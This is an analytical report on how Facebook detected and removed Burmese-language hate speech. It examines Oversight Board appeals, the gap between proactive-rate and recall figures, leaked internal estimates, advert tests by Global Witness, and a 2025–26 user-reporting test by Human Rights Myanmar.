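*Myanmar bot*, a decision by the Oversight Board, the independent body that hears appeals against Facebook's removals, describes how the post was taken down. Facebook's software had sampled a reshare of the post only to train a classifier, but a reviewer marked the reshare as hate speech and Facebook deleted it. An internal account called the Administrative Action Bot, which carries out such follow-up steps without judging content, then sent the original post for review. Two more reviewers judged it hate speech,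 and Facebook removed it. The user appealed, and a fourth reviewer upheld the removal. The user then appealed to the Board and asked for a review by "someone who understands Myanmar Language", although all four reviewers belonged to Facebook's Burmese team.

They had objected to the phrase "$တရုတ်" in a passage about Hong Kong. The dollar sign is short for "sout", a swear word that Facebook translated as "fucking". The second word, "ta-yote", can mean China, its government or Chinese people. Facebook's rules prohibited profanity directed at people because of their national origin, but not attacks on countries.

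Facebook argued that the user had not made clear that "ta-yote" meant the state, so the phrase referred at least partly to people. It also pointed to reports of growing anti-Chinese feeling since the coup and of an arson attack on a Chinese-financed factory in Yangon that had hurt or killed people. Because intent is difficult to determine at scale, Facebook treated the phrase as an attack on both the people and the state unless the user supplied context showing that they meant only the state. It had not published this default.

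The Board overturned the removal. The passage was about China's financial policies in Hong Kong, and two translators, one in Myanmar and one abroad, had no doubt that "ta-yote" meant the state. The Board also considered it relevant that nobody had reported the post, though it acknowledged that this does not always mean a post is permitted. The lack of reports is weak evidence, much weaker than the translators' agreement, because people in Myanmar had learned to expect little from reporting.

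Four Burmese speakers made the same decision, but they were all applying the same guidance, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than it might seem. They may have read the sentence as the translators did and removed the post because the user had not stated outright that it was about the state. In the Oversight Board's *Public Comment Appendix for 2021-007-FB-UA*, Rio and Htaike Htaike Aung ask Facebook to guarantee that native speakers decide every appeal. That guarantee would probably not have saved this post, since a member of the Burmese team had already decided the appeal.

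Commenters also disagreed about the swear word. Free Expression Myanmar, a human rights group, wrote that a schoolteacher might use it to scold a child and suspected that Facebook's knowledge of Burmese was out of date. Another commenter considered it a vulgar and misogynistic reference to female anatomy and thought Facebook should remove the phrase but keep the rest of the post.

In an earlier case, the Oversight Board's *Myanmar post about Muslims*, Facebook's translation differed from the Board's. In October 2020 a user contrasted Muslims' reactions to cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad in France with their silence about China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority. Facebook translated the opening as a claim that something was wrong with Muslims "psychologically", and removed the post under its ban on calling a religious group mentally deficient. The Board's translators wrote that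 "those male Muslims" had something wrong "in their mindset". The Board read the post as a comment on inconsistent reactions and ordered Facebook to restore it. This case is less clear than the other, because even the milder translation is insulting to Muslim men, and the Board called Facebook's caution understandable. Both cases came from users whose posts Facebook had removed, so they do not show how often reviewers made such mistakes or left hate speech up.

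### Errors in training labels

The first reviewer's mistake in the "Myanmar bot" case could also have affected posts that no reviewer had seen. Facebook told the Oversight Board that it had used the removed content as an example of hate speech to train a classifier. One wrong label among thousands would have little effect, but if reviewers followed the default and labelled other posts with the phrase the same way, the classifier would have learned to treat the phrase itself as a violation.

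Suppose reviewers label 100 posts containing the phrase, of which 70 curse the Chinese state and 30 curse Chinese people. Following the default, they mark 95 as hate speech. A classifier that flags all 100 will match 95 percent of the labels, although 70 of the posts are permitted. If engineers test it on posts labelled under the same default, it will seem highly accurate. Reviewers who check its results will also confirm most of them, and their decisions may become new training examples. Random mistakes by individual reviewers would do less damage, because correct labels on similar posts would partly offset them.

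Nobody outside Facebook has shown that this happened. Rio and Htaike Htaike Aung found that the phrase remained on Facebook only in comments users added when sharing someone else's post. They concluded that Facebook had probably put the phrase on a list of slurs and was applying the list only to original posts. Such a list would produce the same false positives without any training.

The Board told Facebook to mark the post as permitted if the company used it for training. That corrects one label, but other posts labelled under the default would keep theirs unless Facebook reviewed them too. In its published response to the case, *2021-007-FB-UA* (2023), Meta says that it restored the post and would look for identical content in a similar context, but it does not mention the training data.

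The Board also recommended that Facebook provide its internal guidance in the languages in which reviewers work, starting where the risks to human rights are greatest. Meta answered in September 2021 that all its reviewers were fluent in English and had lists of local terms and support from regional experts. It planned no further updates on the recommendation. Requiring English makes it easier to apply one set of rules worldwide, but it excludes most people in Myanmar from the job. Fluency in English also does not remove the difficulty with "ta-yote", which can mean either "China" or "Chinese people". English guidance can distinguish the two by using different words, but guidance in Burmese would have to explain how to tell which meaning is intended.

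## How much Burmese hate speech was caught

Facebook's main published measure of its work in Myanmar is the proactive rate, which covers only the posts it removed. Because the rate leaves out hate speech that stayed up, it does not measure recall, the share of all hate speech that Facebook caught. Facebook does not appear to have published a recall estimate for Burmese.

The proactive rate and recall can differ widely. Suppose users write 10,000 hateful posts in three months. Facebook finds 490 of them itself, users report another 10, and Facebook removes all 500. Its proactive rate is 490 out of 500, or 98 percent. Its recall is 500 out of 10,000, or 5 percent, and 9,500 posts stay up. If users stop reporting posts, the proactive rate rises to 100 percent, although recall falls to 4.9 percent.

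Even Facebook's own staff could make the proactive rate sound like the share of all hate speech that Facebook caught. In an interview with Mizzima (2020), Frankel said that Facebook was catching 85 percent in Myanmar before any user reported it, then added that this was out of some 50,000 pieces of hate speech the company had found. Kissane, in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, lists news outlets that misread the worldwide rate this way and reported that Facebook caught about 95 percent of all hate speech.

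### Facebook's figures for Myanmar

Facebook gave figures for nine quarters between 2017 and 2020. The first came from Su and Warofka. Frankel added others in the Mizzima interview and in his post on the 2020 election, and Facebook (2021) gave the last in a statement on the military coup. Multiplying the removals by the proactive rate gives the number of posts Facebook found first. The remaining removals followed a user's report.

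| Quarter | Removals | Proactive rate | Found by Facebook first | Removed after user reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2017 | not given | 13% | – | – |
| Q1 2018 | not given | under 20% | – | – |
| Q2 2018 | not given | 52% | – | – |
| Q3 2018 | 64,000 | 63% | 40,300 | 23,700 |
| Q4 2018 | 55,000 | 68% | 37,400 | 17,600 |
| Q4 2019 | 50,000 | 85% | 42,500 | 7,500 |
| Q1 2020 | 51,000 | 83% | 42,300 | 8,700 |
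| Q2 2020 | 280,000 | 97.8% | 273,800 | 6,200 |
| Q4 2020 | 350,000 | 99% | 346,500 | 3,500 |

Without totals for the first three quarters, it is impossible to tell how much of the early rise came from finding more posts. Su credited both staff and software, and posts that employees found also count as proactive.

From the third quarter of 2018 to the first quarter of 2020, the share of removed hate speech posts that Facebook found before users reported them rose by 20 percentage points. It rose because removals after user reports fell from about 23,700 to 8,700, while Facebook kept finding about 40,000 posts a quarter. If removals after user reports had stayed at 23,700, the share in early 2020 would have been 64 percent, almost the same as in 2018.

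Frankel told Mizzima that there was less hate speech on Facebook in Myanmar than two years before, and pointed to the fall in removals from 55,000 to 50,000. Less hate speech could explain why fewer reports led to removals, but so could users reporting less often or Facebook rejecting more of their reports. The number of reports received would help to distinguish between these explanations. The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, asked Facebook to publish that number worldwide, according to Fortune (2020).

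The number of removals is a poor guide to how much hate speech there is. Frankel took a fall in removals as a sign of less hate speech, but when removals rose to 280,000 within half a year of the quarter he was describing, he presented the rise as progress in detection. Either interpretation may be right, but the count alone is not evidence for it.

The second quarter of 2020 is the only one in the series with a clear jump in detection. Facebook found six and a half times as many posts as in the quarter before, and the figure for the end of the year was higher still. A worldwide change may explain part of the jump. According to AdExchanger's *The amount of hate speech Facebook found on its platform doubled*, Facebook's removals of hate speech doubled worldwide that quarter even though the pandemic had disrupted the work of human reviewers, and Rosen credited automated detection. But removals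 in Myanmar rose more than fivefold, so something specific to the country or the language probably contributed.

The increase may have come from a new or retrained Burmese classifier. That would fit with Facebook's preparations for the November election, although an employee noted in May that one such classifier was not being used. Facebook may also have let its software delete posts at a lower confidence threshold, or remove many copies of the same post at once. Zawgyi conversion is less likely to be the cause by itself, because it had been running since around late 2018 and the number of posts Facebook found did not rise in the year that followed. There may also have been more hate speech.

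If the amount of hate speech was similar in both quarters and all 280,000 removals were correct, Facebook removed at most 18 percent of the hate speech in the first quarter of 2020. Neither condition is certain. An unknown number of the removals were false positives, and people in Myanmar were complaining of undue penalties at the time. According to the Oversight Board, no user had reported the "Myanmar bot" post of 2021, so its removal presumably counted as a successful proactive removal until the Board overturned the decision.

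### The leaked estimates of recall

Facebook estimated recall internally. The estimates became public in 2021 through complaints that the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid filed for Haugen with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (Hendrix, 2021, *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC*). Kissane quotes the relevant passages. In one internal document, employees wrote that Facebook was deleting less than 5 percent of the hate speech posted. They called this optimistic, since earlier and more rigorous estimates were closer to 3 percent. For violence and incitement, the figure was around 0.6 percent. According to another memo, Facebook acted on about 2 percent of hate speech and would find it very difficult to get beyond 10 to 20 percent in the short to medium term.

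Zuckerberg told Congress in 2020 that Facebook removed 94 percent of the hate speech it found, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). As the invented example above shows, a platform can have a proactive rate that high and still catch less than 5 percent of the hate speech posted.

None of these estimates is for Burmese. The only country figure Kissane quotes is for Afghanistan, where Facebook acted on 0.23 percent of hate speech, so the share caught in a single country could be far below the worldwide figure. According to AP, Facebook ranked Myanmar in the top tier of countries at risk and Burmese as a priority language, so it may have caught a larger share of hate speech in Burmese than in most languages. But it had so little training data that the share may instead have been smaller. Kissane adds that the public excerpts are necessarily those that contradict Facebook's statements,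 and that much of their context is missing.

According to the same internal document, one reason for the low recall was that Facebook let a classifier delete posts automatically only at 95 percent precision, meaning that 95 of every 100 posts it deleted had to be real violations. This standard is hard to meet when hate speech is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million posts are hateful, and that a classifier finds 800 of them but also flags 1 percent of the harmless posts. It would then delete almost 10,000 harmless posts. To reach 95 percent precision, engineers would have to let it delete only the posts it scores as most likely to be hateful, perhaps 50 hateful ones and two or three harmless ones. Its recall would then be 5 percent.

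Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, defended this caution. He wrote that a lower threshold would remove more posts by people who describe or condemn the hate speech they have experienced. When the software was less sure, Facebook could send a post to reviewers or show it to fewer people. According to Daily Maverick, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said that the leaked figure referred to hate speech removed automatically. If so, recall was higher with reviewers' decisions included, though the employees' wording, "all of the hate speech posted to Facebook", does not limit the figure to automatic removals.

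Rosen agreed that the proactive rate doesn't show what Facebook misses. He preferred prevalence, the share of views on Facebook that are of hate speech, which was 0.05 percent, or 5 views in every 10,000. Prevalence is a better measure of what people see, but it doesn't measure recall either, since it can be low because most posts are about other things. A worldwide average is also a poor guide to any one country. If Myanmar accounted for 1 percent of views and hate speech were ten times as prevalent there as elsewhere, the worldwide figure would rise only from 0.05 to about 0.055 percent.

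### The advert test of 2022

Outsiders cannot calculate what share of Burmese hate speech Facebook catches because they do not know how much there is, but they can test whether it catches particular examples. Global Witness, a campaign group, did this with adverts, which Facebook reviews before publication. Progressive Voice's *Facebook approves adverts containing hate speech inciting violence and genocide* (2022) reproduces the group's report. Global Witness took eight examples of hate speech against the Rohingya from a United Nations fact-finding mission's report and submitted them as adverts in Burmese. Facebook approved all eight, but no user saw them because the group had scheduled them for a future date and deleted each one after Facebook announced its decision.

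The examples were explicit. One called for more killings of "kalar", a slur. Facebook's efforts to remove that slur in 2017 had also taken down posts about chairs and chickpeas. Several of the examples came from old Facebook posts, and all had appeared in a well-known UN report that covered Facebook's failure in Myanmar.

Facebook did not reply to Global Witness, but Frankel sent a statement to the Associated Press, which broke the story in *‘Kill more’: Facebook fails to detect hate against Rohingya* (2022). He wrote that the company had built a dedicated team of Burmese speakers and invested in Burmese-language technology, but the published part of his statement does not address why the adverts passed.

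Rosie Sharpe of Global Witness conceded that eight adverts is a small number, but concluded that the overwhelming majority of hate speech was likely to get through. The arithmetic mostly supports her conclusion for adverts like these. If Facebook's review caught half of them, all eight would pass only once in 256 such tests. If it caught 31 percent, all eight would pass about once in 20. A high detection rate is very unlikely, but the test cannot distinguish a rate of 5 percent from a rate of 20 percent.

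The result is harder to extend to ordinary posts. Global Witness argued that Facebook claims to hold adverts to an even stricter standard, so a system that misses hate speech in adverts should miss it in posts too. But users also report ordinary posts, and Facebook can consider who wrote them and how they spread. The adverts were also images, so the failure may have occurred when software tried to read the words, and the test had no text version for comparison. The test also didn't involve converting Zawgyi, which is done on stored text.

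A second test suggests the weakness extended beyond Burmese. *Now is the time to kill* describes how Global Witness submitted 12 adverts in Amharic, Ethiopia's main language, again as images. Facebook approved all of them. A spokesperson admitted this was a mistake and said Facebook can review adverts again after they go live. A week later the group submitted two more, and Facebook approved those as well.

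### The cut in proactive enforcement in January 2025

Since Zuckerberg's announcement in January 2025, Meta has focused its proactive enforcement on the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation. It relies more on users to report hate speech, which it now calls "hateful conduct".

Worldwide removals for hateful conduct on Facebook fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025, according to totals Human Rights Myanmar took from Meta's transparency data. The proactive rate fell from 95 percent to between 66 and 74 percent. The decline was therefore in proactive removals, which dropped from about 11.6 million to between 1.6 and 1.9 million, while removals after user reports stayed well under a million and may have risen slightly. Removals for violence and incitement fell even further, from 11.5 million to 1.4 million.

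Other reporting on Meta's figures also shows a fall in removals. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* gives a figure of 3.4 million removals for hateful content from an earlier report after the change, the lowest number since 2018. The highlights in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which cover the second half of 2025, emphasise accuracy and prevalence and give no total for hateful conduct.

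Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 percent. The 2026 highlights put wrongful removals at less than 0.1 percent of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram. Since Meta removes only a tiny part of what people post, this number would be small even if many removals were wrong. Precision, the share of enforcement decisions that were correct, is a more useful measure. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91 percent on Facebook by mid-2026, which means about 9 in every 100 decisions were mistaken. Meta gives no separate figure for Burmese.

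Meta also denies that the change led to more hate speech. In The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), a spokesman said, in response to a report on threats against US politicians, that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025". This is possible despite 80 percent fewer removals if most of the posts Meta used to remove had few viewers or broke no rule. But the prevalence figure also depends on how reviewers label a sample of posts. For example, Meta attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to changes in reviewer training. In Burmese, a default like the one in the "Myanmar bot" case would affect the measurement as well as the removals.

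If Facebook applied the new policy in Myanmar as it did elsewhere, the outcome there would depend more on how it handled user reports, which had long brought little response.

### Human Rights Myanmar's test of 2025–26

Human Rights Myanmar tested this part of the system on its collection of 232 posts, more than half of which targeted the Rohingya. The researchers watched each post for a month without intervening. If it was still online, they then reported it as hateful speech, using several ordinary accounts inside Myanmar with no visible link to the organisation. They appealed whenever Facebook rejected a report.

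| Stage | Posts removed | Posts still online |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 232 |
| After one month of observation | 132 | 100 |
| After 100 reports | 3 | 97 |
| After appeals against 89 rejections | 13 | 84 |

In the first month, 132 of the posts, or 57 percent, disappeared. If Facebook had removed only 5 percent, as in the leaked worldwide estimate, about 12 would have disappeared. But Facebook shows the same notice whoever deletes a post, so some may have been deleted by the people who posted them, and others may have been removed after users reported them. The 57 percent therefore does not measure how much Facebook's software found.

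The figure also doesn't measure recall for Burmese as a whole, because the researchers chose the posts deliberately, from keyword searches, Facebook's recommendations and referrals by other groups. The keyword searches may have inflated the share removed, since known slurs are also the easiest for software to find. But a post that Facebook deleted within minutes would rarely have reached the researchers, so the sample leaves out some of Facebook's successes. The researchers expected posts that met their legal standard to break Facebook's rules too, but Facebook may have disagreed in some cases.

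The sample weakly supports the idea that hate speech without telltale words is harder to catch. Of the posts that compared people to animals, disease or filth, 25 percent were still online at the end, compared with 42 percent of those that relied on invented events or material taken out of context. The two groups contained only about 30 and 50 posts, and the researchers saw no clear pattern. All the posts inciting imminent violence stayed up, but the sample contained only two or three.

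Facebook accepted 3 of the 100 reports, rejected 89 and never decided the other 8. The posts had already been up for a month, and Facebook may have reviewed and approved some of them before, so reports on new posts might succeed more often. On appeal, Facebook reversed 13 of the 89 rejections, about one in seven, although the posts had not changed. Their age and any earlier reviews are less able to explain these reversals.

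The timing of the rejections suggests that Facebook did not examine every report. Most rejected reports were answered exactly 96 or 120 hours after submission, and most rejected appeals exactly 156 hours after. In 2017, activists had noticed answers clustering in a similar way around 48 hours. Human Rights Myanmar suspects that Facebook automatically rejects reports that reach a deadline, perhaps to keep the queue short, but acknowledges that it cannot prove this. Facebook might instead make decisions earlier and send them out in batches, but then the 16 acceptances should also have arrived at fixed times, and they did not.

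The median wait was 4 days for a report and 6.5 days for an appeal. By then, most people who were going to see a post had probably seen it.

The study cannot show whether the January 2025 policy made enforcement in Myanmar worse, because nobody had run the same test before the change. Meta's reports cannot show this either, because they give only worldwide totals. From 2026 they appear twice a year instead of quarterly, which Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) matches reporting requirements under European Union law. Human Rights Myanmar also did not compare posts in Zawgyi with posts in Unicode, or posts in Burmese with posts in the country's other languages, so its results do not show how much encoding or language affected what Facebook caught.
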